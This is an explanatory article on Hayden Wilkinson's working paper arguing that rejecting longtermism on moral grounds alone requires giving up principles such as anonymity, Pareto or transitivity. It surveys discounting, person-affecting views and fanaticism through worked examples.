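# Hayden Wilkinson's "How to neglect the long term" and discounting far-future value

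## The claim that longtermism can be rejected without looking at the facts

Longtermism is the view that, in at least some of the most important decisions people face today, which option is best depends on which is best for the long-term future, meaning the coming centuries and millennia. The view took shape among Oxford philosophers in the effective altruism movement, which looks for the ways of helping others that do the most good. It reached a general audience in 2022 with William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. Many philosophers and journalists replied that longtermism is false, and some said it is obviously false. In *How to neglect the long term*, Hayden Wilkinson (2023) examines one kind of reply, which holds that longtermism fails on moral grounds alone, so nobody needs to find out how many people will live in the future or how well we could help them. He asks what else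 a person must give up to say this.

Wilkinson works out what we would have to accept to justify neglecting the long term, thinks it is too much to accept, and suggests that opponents of longtermism would do better to argue about the facts. Despite the paper's title, he does not recommend neglecting anyone or propose a rate at which to discount future well-being.

The paper is dated August 2023, and the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, where Wilkinson was a research fellow, issued it as a working paper that September. He has since become a lecturer at the University of Western Australia. The paper does not seem to have been published in a journal. The institute's listing for Wilkinson gives no journal for it, whereas the next paper in the series, his *Egyptology and Fanaticism* (2023), is listed as accepted by *Philosophical Studies*. The directory PhilPeople lists several of his publications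 from 2023 and 2024 but not this one. A later journal version remains possible. The working paper still looks like a draft, because its first page invites comments and many of its cross-references are off by one section.

### What the view says

Wilkinson takes his definition of longtermism from Hilary Greaves and MacAskill's *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). He reads longtermism as an axiological claim, about which outcomes or risky prospects are better than others, rather than a deontic claim, about what someone ought to do. So someone could accept longtermism and still believe that parents may favour their own children, or that nobody may kill for the sake of posterity. Greaves and MacAskill also defend a deontic version, but only for decisions where the stakes are very high, no serious moral constraint stands in the way, and the agent has little claim to favour their own projects.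 Choosing a charity might be such a decision.

The definition covers only some decisions, and whether longtermism is true may depend on what the world is like. If nothing we did could affect anyone born after 2100, longtermism would be false under every moral theory.

About 8 billion people were alive at the start of 2023. Wilkinson suggests that humanity's descendants may outnumber them by more than 100,000 to 1 if it does not destroy itself fairly soon, and he cites an estimate that the Earth will stay habitable for another billion years. His argument does not require that we should bring all these descendants into existence, though people often take longtermists to mean that. He holds that being born in 2960 instead of 1960 does not make a person's well-being matter less, any more than race, sex or nationality does. So if vast numbers of people will live whatever we do, a decision that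 changes how well they all live has far higher stakes than one that changes only how well this century's people live. Whether anyone can make such a difference and how large the future population will be are separate questions. The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the inference from a habitable Earth to an enormous expected population. Wilkinson disagrees with him, but cites his work as an example of resisting longtermism on factual grounds.

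### The critics

Wilkinson lists eleven works, dated 2021 to 2023, whose authors in his view reject longtermism regardless of the facts. According to Wilkinson, they suggest that longtermism requires consequentialism (the theory that right acts are those with the best outcomes), utilitarianism, the total view (that an outcome is as good as the sum of well-being in it), or ranking gambles by their expected value, so that denying any of these would be enough to defeat it. He thinks other philosophers have already refuted that suggestion by deriving longtermist conclusions from theories that rank outcomes by average well-being, from egalitarian theories, and from decision theories that permit risk aversion. This still leaves open how much a critic must deny to reject longtermism.

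One of the eleven is Kieran Setiya's *The New Moral Mathematics*, a 2022 review of MacAskill's book in the *Boston Review*. Setiya accepts the big numbers, and calculates that another million years at a tenth of today's population would add 8 trillion people. He objects to "contentious, counterintuitive claims" about the value of adding people to the world. Katie Steele's *Neutrality about creating good lives* (2022) quotes his conclusion that if an extra good life makes the world neither better nor worse, then "our ethical equations are not swamped by small risks of extinction." In the same passage, Setiya says that we should care about making life better for those who will exist. Wilkinson's case for high stakes also concerns how well future people live, so an objection to counting extra lives does not by itself undermine that case. Steele replies to Setiya that neutrality about extra lives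 has longtermist implications of its own.

In *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, another review of the book, Michael Plant (2023) makes a moral argument of the kind Wilkinson has in mind. Suppose that because of some policy Angela never exists and Bob exists instead. The policy is not better for Angela, and on Plant's view it is not better for Bob either, since existing is never better for a person than not existing. Nearly every policy changes who exists in the long run, so Plant concludes that "we cannot make the far future better for anyone in particular." But he also argues from facts, so the charge of ignoring them applies to only half of his review. He doubts that slavery would have lasted without the early abolitionists, and he points out that even if they brought its end forward by 300 years, this would be a short-term success by the standard of a million years. He sees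 no good evidence that our time is pivotal, and he suspects that we cannot change the far future.

It fits Alice Crary awkwardly for a different reason. Wilkinson quotes a line from Crary's *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023) describing the longtermist belief that every additional person with adequate well-being improves the world. Crary denies that there is a coherent abstract question here to answer, though the line, read on its own, suggests that she holds the opposite belief. She thinks that adding up well-being from a detached standpoint hides the just and unjust relationships on which right action depends, and that the proper response to the puzzles of population ethics is "to dissolve not solve them." She would therefore reject the first step of each of Wilkinson's arguments, which is to rank outcomes by who has how much well-being. She would also need another basis for the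 modest judgement that things go better when the same people all live better lives, because that too is a ranking by well-being.

Wilkinson quotes Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp's remark that the non-utilitarian case for strong longtermism "is, for now, weak." They were assessing the arguments available in 2021, not claiming that longtermism would be false whatever the circumstances.

The position Wilkinson attacks is clear, though the people he names hold it to different degrees. His results bear on that position regardless of who holds it.

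### Three facts the critic may keep

Nobody could reject longtermism under all conceivable facts. Wilkinson remarks that if we could help only people in the far future, longtermism would be very hard to deny. He therefore lets the critic rely on three facts, which he calls obvious and which all count against longtermism.

Wilkinson first assumes that some available option will certainly benefit everyone now alive, and by as much as we could otherwise benefit future people. He admits that this isn't true, but grants it to make the rival to longtermism as attractive as possible.

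Second, any attempt to improve the far future has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding. He imagines someone who gives a modest sum to a group campaigning against nuclear weapons. The gift will probably make no difference to what the group achieves, and the war the group aims to prevent might never have happened anyway. He allows one plausible exception, investing money for later generations to spend when they need it most.

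The third fact is that whenever we improve the far future, we also change who lives in it. Each of us grew from one egg and one sperm, and if our parents had conceived a child a month later, that child would have been somebody else. Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, calls this the Time-Dependence Claim. Any policy large enough to alter the lives of millions also alters when people meet and conceive. The differences multiply with each generation, and after a few centuries almost nobody living under one policy would have existed under another.

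Parfit's best-known illustration is a case he named Depletion, in which a community can either use up certain resources or conserve them. If it depletes them, the quality of life will be slightly higher for two centuries than under conservation, then much lower for many centuries, because people will have to find substitutes for what their ancestors consumed. Depletion looks like the worse choice, but it is hard to find anyone for whom it is worse. The people living in the bad centuries would never have existed under conservation, and their lives, though poorer than the lives others would have had, are still worth living. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* places Depletion among the most persuasive examples of a bad act that is bad for no one. According to the same entry, a responsible environmental choice likewise very probably improves no particular future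 person's life, and instead brings a different and better-off set of people into existence.

Wilkinson at first also assumes that the number of future people can stay the same, but he drops this assumption when he turns to extinction.

### In-Principle Longtermism and the two outcomes

With these facts fixed, Wilkinson states the claim that a critic must deny in order to reject longtermism whatever the remaining facts may be. He names it In-Principle Longtermism. There is some outcome *O*, some probability *p* of at most 1/1000, and some pair of prospects fitting the following descriptions, such that the second is better than the first:

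- *P*(Present): for certain, an outcome in which all the present people have higher well-being than they have in *O*.
- *P*(Future): with probability 1 − *p*, the outcome *O*; with probability *p*, an outcome in which the same present people exist with the same well-being as in *O*, while the future people are an entirely different set from those in *O*, and perhaps better off.

The claim's wording doesn't specify how future people fare under *P*(Present), so one could make the claim trivially true by choosing a *P*(Present) with a dreadful future. Wilkinson's arguments always give those people okay lives, which is the sensible way to read the claim. His arguments also differ slightly from the wording in where the population changes. In them, the same future people exist under *P*(Future) whether the gamble succeeds or fails, and a different set exists under *P*(Present).

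In-Principle Longtermism could be true even if longtermism is false. Longtermism also requires that people face choices like this in some of their most important decisions, with high enough stakes and good enough odds.

Much of the paper leaves risk aside and compares two outcomes that simplify Parfit's choice between depleting and conserving. In Great Present, Okay Future, the few people alive now have great lives, and many more future people have lives that are okay but still worth living. In Okay Present, Great Future, the same present people have okay lives, and a different large set of future people have great ones. The smallest version has one present person and two future people in each outcome. Here 1 stands for a great life, 0 for an okay life, and a dash for someone who never exists.

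| | Present person | Future person A | Future person B | Future person C | Future person D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Present, Okay Future | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Okay Present, Great Future | 0 | – | – | 1 | 1 |

The second row contains more total well-being. But the first row is better for the present person and, on Plant's view, worse for nobody, since A and B would otherwise not exist. A critic could deny on this basis that Okay Present, Great Future is ever the better outcome. One could also accept that it is sometimes better and still reject In-Principle Longtermism, which adds the 1 in 1,000 chance, but Wilkinson argues that there are few plausible ways to hold both positions.

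### What an impossibility result can show

Wilkinson argues through impossibility results, which are proofs that certain claims cannot all be true. If three principles jointly imply that Okay Present, Great Future is better, nobody can consistently accept all three and deny that verdict. The proof does not show which claim to abandon. A longtermist will keep the principles and accept the verdict, while a critic who finds the verdict absurd may take the proof as evidence that one of the principles is false. To choose between these responses, we have to judge which claim we have the least reason to believe. Wilkinson says that the drawbacks of denying the verdict are, in his view, "collectively too great to bear", which is a judgement about plausibility and not part of the proofs. He supports it with several results that rest on different principles, so a critic who drops one principle to escape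 one result may still face the next.

How much the results prove also depends on the word "some" in In-Principle Longtermism, and Wilkinson does not discuss how that word affects a more moderate critic. Denying that some pair of prospects fits the description means claiming that no pair does, however large the future population, however great its gain and however small the sacrifice. This includes a choice between slightly improving one present person's life and creating a 1 in 1,000 chance that a trillion future people have wonderful lives instead of okay ones.

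A critic can reject longtermism in every realistic case without making so strong a claim. Suppose the critic gives a far-future person's gain one trillionth of the weight of the same gain to a person alive now. If future people outnumber the present 8 billion by 100,000 to 1, there will be 800 trillion of them. A 1 in 1,000 chance of benefiting them all then has a weighted value of 0.8, less than the value of 1 for a sure benefit of the same size to a single present person. But with ten times as many future people, the weighted value would be 8, so this critic has to accept In-Principle Longtermism. The example doesn't show that anyone could justify so small a weight.

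Wilkinson could answer that this critic now relies on a fact, the size of the future, as he said critics must. But the critic may rely on it only very slightly, since a smaller weight would protect against a still larger future. Wilkinson first describes his opponents as believing that longtermism would remain false if circumstances were "slightly different", or the future larger, or our opportunities better. A critic can believe that without believing that longtermism would remain false however much the facts changed.

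Someone who argues as Plant does about Angela and Bob cannot hold this moderate position, because that argument does not depend on how many Bobs there would be or how well they would live. If it works at all, it works against futures of every size, so they have to deny In-Principle Longtermism.

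## The view that later or not-yet-determined people count for less

A critic of longtermism might give less weight to the well-being of far-future people because they will live later, or because who they will be depends on what we do now. Someone could accept one of these reasons without the other. Both are easiest to assess without risk, so suppose that we can simply choose between "Great Present, Okay Future" and "Okay Present, Great Future".

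### People who live later

Pure time preference gives well-being less weight merely because it comes later. It is one part of the rate at which economists discount future consumption. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, trace the standard formula to Frank Ramsey's work of 1928:

r = δ + ηg

Here g is the expected rate of economic growth, η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people grow richer, and δ is pure time preference. The ηg term depends on later people probably being richer, so a critic who relies on it is already making an empirical argument. Only δ gives well-being less weight because it occurs later.

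Small discount rates have large effects over long periods. If δ is 1% a year, well-being 500 years from now has a weight of 1/1.01^500, so one life now counts for as much as about 145 lives then. Riedener, in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, calculates that if each year's goods matter 99.99% as much as the previous year's, our interests matter more than 10^43 times as much as those of people living a million years from now.

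Most philosophers think δ should be zero. The best case against this view may be in Lloyd's *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations* (2021). Lloyd imagines a woman in a bunker who can disarm only one of two missiles. One will destroy a town of 5,000 people in five days, and the other will destroy a town of 6,000 people in seventy years. Many of the people Lloyd asked thought she should save the smaller town. A 2003 survey by Shane Frederick gives this case mixed support. In it, 64% of respondents said a death in a hundred years was as bad as a death next year, but 54% preferred saving 100 lives now and 50 in 25 years to saving 55 now and 105 in 25 years.

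Lloyd compares nearness in time to friendship or shared nationality, which many philosophers think strengthen our duties. Since nothing travels faster than light or into the past, each of us can affect only a certain region of space and time. Our region overlaps almost entirely with that of someone living next week, but less with that of someone living in seventy years. Lloyd suggests that people whose regions overlap share a moral burden, and that sharing it strengthens their duties to one another. He admits he does not yet know how to define the degree of overlap. It is also unclear why being able to affect the same events should matter in the way friendship does.

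Riedener thinks that lateness in itself doesn't matter. If the universe froze at midnight for a thousand years without anyone noticing, you would have just as much reason to buy your partner a present for tomorrow. But he offers other reasons to care less about people in the very distant future. Their friendships, art and virtues will probably be so unlike ours that we can't appreciate what makes their lives good, and he thinks it inauthentic to organise our lives around goods we don't appreciate. He compares this to teaching Zen without understanding it. Any good we do them will also depend on a vast number of causes we can't foresee, so it adds little meaning to our lives. He accepts that these reasons weaken if well-being is just pleasure, since we understand pleasure well enough.

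These are claims about what we have reason or duty to do, and they don't imply that Great Present, Okay Future is the better outcome. Lloyd himself relies on this difference when he says that the 64% who called the two deaths equally bad were judging outcomes, so their answer doesn't count against his claim about duties. Beard and Kaczmarek also defend a pure time preference, partly on grounds of equality and special duties, but they find it absurd to say that present well-being is more valuable in itself. A critic could agree with all these authors and still accept longtermism as Wilkinson defines it, because his definition concerns only which options are better.

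A critic who thinks an outcome's value depends on when people live must reject two attractive principles. One is anonymity, which says that swapping who has which level of well-being leaves an outcome equally good. Suppose Ann lives now and has a great life, with well-being 1, while Ben lives in 500 years and has an okay life, with well-being 0. If we swap their levels of well-being, a critic who discounts at 1% a year must say that the outcome's value falls from 1 to 1/145.

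Same-Person Pareto applies only to outcomes in which exactly the same people exist. One such outcome is better than another if some people are better off in it and none are worse off, and the two are equally good if each person has the same well-being in both. If we instead swap the dates, so that Ben lives today and Ann in 500 years, neither person's well-being changes, but the discounted value again falls from 1 to 1/145. Ann had to grow from a particular egg and sperm, but she could still have lived in another century if somebody had frozen the embryo.

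Wilkinson credits the observation that this kind of Pareto principle ignores dates to Tyler Cowen's *Consequentialism Implies a Zero Rate of Intergenerational Discount* (1992). As Samida and Weisbach summarise it, Cowen argued from four axioms, including Pareto indifference, that anyone who judges by consequences must use a zero discount rate between generations. *Equity between overlapping generations* reaches the same rate by a different argument. If we give equal weight to everyone alive at any one time, and each generation overlaps with the next, we must give everyone equal weight whatever their date of birth.

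Even if the critic gives up both principles, discounting at a positive rate does not deny In-Principle Longtermism, just as a weight of one trillionth did not, because enough future people can still outweigh the present. Wilkinson does not draw this consequence for discounting, but it follows from his definition. If the critic discounts at 1% a year and multiplies benefits by their probability, a 1 in 1,000 chance of benefiting more than about a quadrillion people 500 years from now would outweigh giving everyone now alive the same benefit for certain. No one expects there to be that many people, but that is a prediction about the size of the future population.

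Combined with such predictions, a time preference greatly reduces the weight of the far future. If the population stays constant and we discount well-being at 1% a year, all the well-being after the next 500 years counts for about as much as eight months' worth today. But if the population grew faster than 1% a year forever, the discounted total would also grow without limit. So pure time preference defeats longtermism only in combination with facts that limit the size of future populations.

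Its defenders largely accept this. Lloyd rejects a constant discount rate because, over a long enough time, it would make saving one person today more important than saving a billion people later. He thinks no distance in time could justify that, so the weight of later lives must level off somewhere above zero. Riedener likewise grants that dividing future people's interests by any fixed factor does not defeat the longtermist argument if there are enough future people. He appeals instead to a limited priority for contemporaries that no number of distant people can override, because a life devoted entirely to the far future would be alienating. But he does not think this priority always applies, and he concludes that we should probably spend much more on the far future than we do.

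Christian Tarsney and Wilkinson have discussed discounting for a different purpose, as a way to compare futures that contain infinite amounts of well-being.

### People whose existence depends on our choice

The person-affecting view doesn't depend on when people live. In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley traces the appeal of such views to the claims that one outcome cannot be better than another unless it is better for someone, and that existing cannot be better for a person than not existing. Together, these claims imply that Okay Present, Great Future cannot be the better outcome, since it is better for no one. Wilkinson notes that both Plant and Setiya appeal to this reason.

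Plant adds that most far-future people are hypothetical. MacAskill compares distance in time to distance in space, but people on the other side of the world exist whatever we do, and we can harm them. Plant doubts that we can harm someone who never exists, any more than we can harm James Bond, though he admits that Bond is fictional rather than hypothetical. If we knew that a particular person would be alive in the year 3000, Plant would count them the same as anyone alive today. He rejects only the inference that because future people count, so does anyone who might exist in the future.

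This reasoning depends on what Thornley calls a narrow view. On a wide view, we pair each person who would exist under one choice with a counterpart who would exist under the other, even if they are different people, and treat each pair as one person. The future people of Great Present, Okay Future do worse than their counterparts, so a wide view will usually favour the Great Future if there are enough future people. A critic who rejects that verdict for every population size has to say that it matters which particular people exist.

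Wilkinson offers three results against the view that Okay Present, Great Future is never better. One uses Average-Total-Equality Dominance, the principle that an outcome is better if it has more total well-being, a higher average and less variance (spread around the average). The smallest example compares (1; 0, 0) with (0; 1, 1), where the number before the semicolon is the present person's well-being. Both outcomes have a variance of 0.222, so the principle doesn't apply. It does apply if the Great Future contains a third future person, because (0; 1, 1, 1) has a higher total, a higher average and a lower variance of 0.188. But the critic may then object that adding a person shouldn't decide which outcome is better.

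Some theorists reject the principle for other reasons. Total prioritarians, who give a gain more weight the worse off its recipient is, can prefer four people with middling lives to one person with a splendid life, even if the splendid life contains more well-being than the four middling lives combined. This doesn't help the critic much, because they still rank (0; 1, 1) above (1; 0, 0).

The result from Anonymity needs no extra people. It has three steps:

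1. Great Present, Okay Future is (1; 0, 0) and Okay Present, Great Future is (0; 1, 1), with different future people. Rearrange the levels of the second among the people of the first, to get (1; 1, 0). By Anonymity, this is exactly as good as Okay Present, Great Future.
2. Compare (1; 1, 0) with (1; 0, 0). The same three people exist in both, one of them is better off, and none is worse off. By Same-Person Pareto, (1; 1, 0) is better.
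3. By transitivity, Okay Present, Great Future is better than Great Present, Okay Future.

The argument does not involve weighing one person's loss against other people's gains. Many critics think that longtermists go wrong by adding up benefits across people, but even a critic who refuses to do this still has to answer the argument. It works for any future population larger than the present one, provided that both outcomes contain the same number of people.

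The obvious reply is to reject Anonymity. On a narrow person-affecting view, (1; 1, 0) is better than Okay Present, Great Future, because the one person who exists in both is better off in the first. Someone who holds this view already rejects the idea that we could exchange one set of people for another without changing anything important. Wilkinson expects this reply and concedes that a critic of longtermism may give up little by rejecting Anonymity, so he gives another result that does not rely on it.

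### Three outcomes in a circle

This result adds an invented third outcome, with a fifth possible future person, E, to the two outcomes in the earlier table.

| | Present person | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Present, Okay Future | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | – | – |
| Okay Present, Great Future | 0 | – | – | 1 | 1 | – |
| Third outcome | – | 1 | – | 0 | – | 0 |

Under a simple person-affecting rule, one outcome is better than another if it is better for the people who exist in both. Great Present, Okay Future is then better than Okay Present, Great Future, because only the present person exists in both. Okay Present, Great Future is better than the third outcome, because only C exists in both and C is better off in the former. But the third outcome is better than Great Present, Okay Future, because only A exists in both and A is better off in the third. These rankings form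 a cycle, so the rule must be wrong if betterness is transitive.

A critic could avoid this rule and claim only that trading a present person's great life for the great lives of a different set of future people never makes things better. Wilkinson shows that this weaker claim also leads to problems if we accept Same-Number Comparability, the principle that when two outcomes contain the same number of people, either one is better or they are equally good. By Same-Person Pareto, it doesn't matter when anyone lives, so we can treat either C or A as the present person.

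1. Put C in that role. Moving from Okay Present, Great Future to the third outcome takes away C's great life, as the trade does, but gives a great life to only one of the two new people. The critic denies that even the full trade is an improvement, so this move cannot be one either.
2. Put A in that role. By the same reasoning, moving from the third outcome to Great Present, Okay Future is not an improvement.
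3. So no step around the circle is an improvement. As all three outcomes are comparable, each is at least as good as the next, and by transitivity all three are equally good.
4. Now raise B's life in Great Present, Okay Future from 0 to 1. By Same-Person Pareto this improves the outcome, so it is now better than the third outcome. But moving to it from the third outcome gives A an okay life instead of a great one, and gives two different people great lives. This is exactly the trade that the critic said is never an improvement.

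The simplest escape is to reject Same-Number Comparability and say that outcomes with different people are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. This is consistent, and someone who thinks that existence benefits nobody might find it natural. But the critic can then no longer say that Great Present, Okay Future is always the better outcome. If the trade always makes things worse, then by the same relabelling Okay Present, Great Future is better than the third outcome, and the third outcome is better than Great Present, Okay Future, so the circle returns without any assumption about comparability. Wilkinson doesn't spell this out, but it means that this escape would make longtermism false without letting anyone say that helping the present is better.

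The incomparability would also apply in cases where few people want it. Thornley discusses a choice between creating a healthy person with well-being 100 and a different, unhealthy person with well-being 1. If outcomes with different people are incomparable, creating the healthy person is no better. Nor would it be better to accept a pinprick today so that a billion people had wonderful lives instead of a different billion having barely tolerable ones. Ralf Bader's more selective theory ranks populations of equal size by total well-being and treats populations of different sizes as incomparable. But this still makes Okay Present, Great Future better whenever both options contain the same number of people, so the theory can help the critic only where our choices change how many people exist.

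Somebody might reply that the third outcome is irrelevant because the present person doesn't exist in it, and we can never choose an outcome in which people already alive never existed. That would be a good reply if the question were what to choose. Some defenders of person-affecting views talk about permissible choices, and Thornley notes that they often add a special rule for choices among three or more options. What we may do can then depend on which options we have, and the view need not lead to a circle. But a critic who appeals to permissible choices is, like Lloyd, no longer disputing which outcome is better.

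### A person who divides

Thornley raises a different objection, using imaginary cases in which one person divides into two. Surgeons could split Anna's brain and put each half into a replica of her body, and Lefty and Righty would wake up with her memories and character. Without the operation, Anna will have a life worth 80 and then die. If she has it, her life before the split will be worth 70, and Lefty's and Righty's lives afterwards will be worth 100 each.

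If Lefty and Righty are extra people, whose good lives give us no reason to create them, then the stricter person-affecting views forbid the operation, since Anna's own score falls from 80 to 70. Yet the operation seems good for Anna, who continues in both of them in every way that matters in ordinary survival. Counting each of them at half weight doesn't solve the problem. If Anna had 10 before the split and Lefty and Righty had 60 each, the total would be 10 + 30 + 30 = 70, still less than 80, but Thornley argues that this too is better for Anna than not dividing.

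If the people who result from division are not extra, their well-being counts in full, and person-affecting views face a new form of implications that people adopted them to avoid. Suppose we could divide everyone on Earth many times, turning each wonderful life into a great number of lives barely worth living. If we add up well-being and must do what is best, we ought to divide everyone when enough people would result. Thornley finds this about as hard to accept as the parallel conclusion about creating new people, which counts against the total view.

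A defender can answer that people who divide benefit from it, whereas creating strangers benefits nobody. Thornley replies that we should also consider the resulting people, each of whom has a mediocre life and is continuous with someone who would otherwise have had a wonderful one. In a related case, where the present generation makes a large sacrifice for people who will split off from it, he admits that he has "run out of arguments" and finds the benefit to us no great comfort. The defender's answer seems fairly strong there, since person-affecting views are concerned with whether anyone benefits. Thornley's cases should trouble people who hold the view because they dislike large sacrifices for the future, but the cases give less reason for doubt to people who hold it because they think an outcome can be better only if it is better for somebody.

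## The view that a small chance should not outweigh a sure benefit

A critic could accept that Okay Present, Great Future is the better outcome and still refuse to gamble on it. Present people would give up a sure benefit, and in at least 999 cases out of 1,000 nobody would gain anything. This objection is about how to rank risky prospects, so it doesn't depend on when future people live or who they are.

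Russell (2023) notes in *On two arguments for fanaticism* that, by one of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimates, reducing the risk of existential catastrophe by one in a million million million million would be better than saving a hundred thousand lives. Anyone who made that trade would almost certainly sacrifice a hundred thousand people for nothing. The general view, which philosophers call fanaticism, is that for any sure benefit and any chance above zero, some finite prize is large enough to make the chance better than the benefit.

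### Ways to resist long odds

The simplest way to avoid fanaticism is to ignore very small chances. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, object that we can describe any outcome so finely that each version of it has a tiny probability. Ten more years of happy life, for example, could go in countless slightly different ways. They suggest a better rule, which ignores a gamble's best and worst outcomes when the chance of doing at least that well or that badly is below a threshold, except to break ties.

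A critic could instead put a ceiling on value, so that beyond some point a larger prize is hardly any better. Risk aversion can have the same effect. In expected utility theory, being risk-averse means that each extra unit of a good adds less utility than the one before, and if the additions shrink fast enough, total utility has a ceiling. The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory instead gives extra weight to a gamble's worse outcomes. This reduces the weight of a 1 in 1,000 chance, but not to zero, so a large enough prize still outweighs a sure benefit unless utility also has a ceiling.

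A critic can rule out Bostrom's trade by disregarding chances below one in a million, but to deny In-Principle Longtermism, the critic has to disregard chances as large as 1 in 1,000. We would think a surgeon negligent for ignoring a 1 in 1,000 risk of killing a patient.

A ceiling on value helps the critic even less. The gamble only has to beat one sure benefit, which can be tiny. Suppose a better future would add 1 to the value of the world and no future could add more. A 1 in 1,000 chance of that future is worth 0.001, which is more than a sure benefit of 0.0001 to one present person. So a critic who believes in a ceiling, or in Buchak's theory, can reject many gambles on the far future but not all. Among these approaches, only a cut-off above 1 in 1,000 rules out every such gamble.

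One can reject fanaticism without rejecting longtermism. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* defends a moderate decision theory that avoids fanaticism. Barrett grants that biases affect how people think about small probabilities, but still takes fanaticism's verdicts to be a counterexample to expected value theory. Such a moderate need not regard a probability of 1 in 1,000 as tiny. According to a summary of *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, Petra Kosonen argues that discounting small probabilities doesn't undermine the case for longtermism.

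### What risk aversion recommends

Whether risk aversion favours a sure benefit to people alive now depends on what the worst outcomes are. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, imagines a donor who can do nothing, give to a Happy Future Fund that makes extinction less likely, or give to a Quiet End Foundation that works towards a painless end to humanity. He puts the chance of extinction in the next century at 1 in 100, and assumes that either donation would change it by 1 in 100,000. He puts the chance of a billion years of wonderful lives at 1 in 100,000, and the chance of a billion years of misery, as bad as the wonderful future is good, at 1 in 10 million. Giving to the Happy Future Fund has by far the highest expected value.

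But preventing extinction also makes the miserable future more likely, and a risk-averse theory gives that future extra weight. Suppose we use Buchak's theory and raise the probability of doing at least as well as each outcome to the power of 1.5. Someone this risk-averse would still prefer a 50% chance of 100 units of a good to 30 units for certain, and Pettigrew thinks most people would permit the opposite preference. With his figures, the wonderful future has a weight of about 3 in 100 million and the miserable one about 15 in 100 million, so the theory ranks the Quiet End Foundation highest.

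Pettigrew is agnostic about what to conclude from this argument, and expects many readers to treat it as a reason to reject either consequentialism or the longtermist's account of value. The argument doesn't support neglecting the long term, because the best option still depends on what happens over the next billion years.

Buchak (2022), in *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving?*, reaches the much less drastic conclusion that risk aversion can be a good reason to divide money among several charities instead of giving it all to the most promising one. Her theory gives bad outcomes extra weight, so it can also strengthen the case for preventing a catastrophe if that catastrophe is the worst thing that might happen.

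### A thousand small steps

Beckstead and Thomas use a story to illustrate the trouble with refusing long odds. You are on your deathbed, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years that works with probability 0.999. You accept, and he offers a hundred years with probability 0.999². Each trade looks good. After 50,000 trades you have a ticket for 10^50,000 years, but its chance of working is less than one in 10^21, and you die that night.

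Wilkinson adapts this argument to the far future:

1. Start with Okay Present, Great Future for certain. The critic accepts that this is better than Great Present, Okay Future.
2. Lower the chance of the great future from 1 to 0.999, with okay lives for everyone if the gamble fails. In return, make the future people's lives vastly better if it succeeds.
3. Keep lowering the chance by 0.001 and improving the prize. After 999 steps, the chance of winning is 1 in 1,000.

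If every step is an improvement, then by transitivity the final gamble is better than Great Present, Okay Future, and In-Principle Longtermism is true. A critic who rejects a step however much the prize grows must accept Timidity, the view that for some prize and some probability of winning it, no larger prize makes up for even a tiny drop in that probability. Wilkinson's formal definition requires this to hold for every prize at that probability, but his argument depends on Beckstead and Thomas's weaker version, in which it holds for at least one prize.

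The later steps are proportionally large, since the last one halves the chance from 0.002 to 0.001. But we could instead reduce the chance by 1% of its current size each time, which would take 688 steps.

Someone who believes that value has a ceiling will stop at a step that depends on how high the ceiling is. Suppose an okay future is worth 0, the sure Great Future is worth 1, and no future can be worth more than 10. If each prize is just large enough to make its gamble better than the last, it must be worth slightly more than 1 divided by the chance of winning. After 899 steps, the chance is 0.101 and the prize is worth about 9.9. The next prize would have to be worth more than 10, so this person refuses step 900. They would refuse sooner if the prizes grew faster.

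The critic can defend this refusal by arguing that the future on offer by step 900 is almost as good as any future could be, so a bigger prize adds too little value to justify more risk. This is reasonable if value has a ceiling, but Beckstead and Thomas show that a ceiling has strange consequences. If enough good things happened long ago in remote galaxies, the world might already be close to the ceiling, in which case rescuing hundreds of millions of people from extreme poverty would have only trivial value. A ceiling can also make people absurdly cautious. Suppose a coin toss will give you 10^10 years of happy life on heads or an hour of misery on tails. If 10^10 years is already close enough to the ceiling, you shouldn't accept an extra second of misery on tails to increase the prize on heads to 10^80 years.

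They also argue that even a single timid refusal is hard to defend, because we can divide the refused step into smaller ones. Suppose we have a 0.1 chance of saving 1,000 lives, and no prize would make up for reducing this chance to 0.099. Now we change the gamble so that a win usually saves 10,000 people, but in 1% of wins saves only 999. This looks like a great improvement. We repeat the change, each time multiplying the usual prize by ten and taking one life from the unlucky case. After 1,000 changes, we have a 0.099 chance of saving a vast number of people and otherwise save nobody, which is the gamble the critic refused.

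Fanaticism has serious problems too. Beckstead and Thomas prove that a fanatic who accepts a weak dominance principle must regard some gambles as better than every one of those gambles' possible outcomes. They also show that fanatics would prefer any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any finite good. The fanatics' distant descendants might spend nearly all their resources looking for an infinite payoff that they were almost certain didn't exist, when they could have built a utopia. But these problems don't support stopping before 1 in 1,000, because if the ceiling in the example were 2,000 instead of 10, the critic could take all 999 steps and still avoid fanaticism.

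### A gamble that is better for each person

Wilkinson's next argument is based on the prospects a gamble gives each person ex ante, meaning before anyone knows the outcome. Under Same-Person Ex Ante Pareto, one option is better than another if it gives everyone at least as good a prospect and gives someone a better one. This principle applies when the same people exist whatever we choose and however things turn out. Wilkinson combines it with Personal Expectationalism, the view that a prospect is better for a person if it gives them higher expected well-being.

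In this example, an okay life is worth 0, a great life 1 and a fantastic life 1,001. In Okay Present, Great Future, future people are sure to have great lives, worth 1 to each of them. A gamble gives the same people a 1 in 1,000 chance of fantastic lives and otherwise okay ones, which is worth 1.001 to each. Present people have okay lives either way, so the gamble is better than Okay Present, Great Future. By transitivity, it is also better than Great Present, Okay Future.

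A future person might reasonably prefer the sure great life, since the gamble will almost certainly leave them with an okay one. So Wilkinson offers a version of the argument that allows people some risk aversion. It assumes only that, however good a prize is for a person, a sufficiently better one would make up for a tiny drop in their chance of winning. He calls the denial of this Personal Timidity. For example, if a life's value to a risk-averse person were the square root of its well-being, the argument would still work, but a fantastic life would need a well-being above 1,000,000 instead of 1,000.

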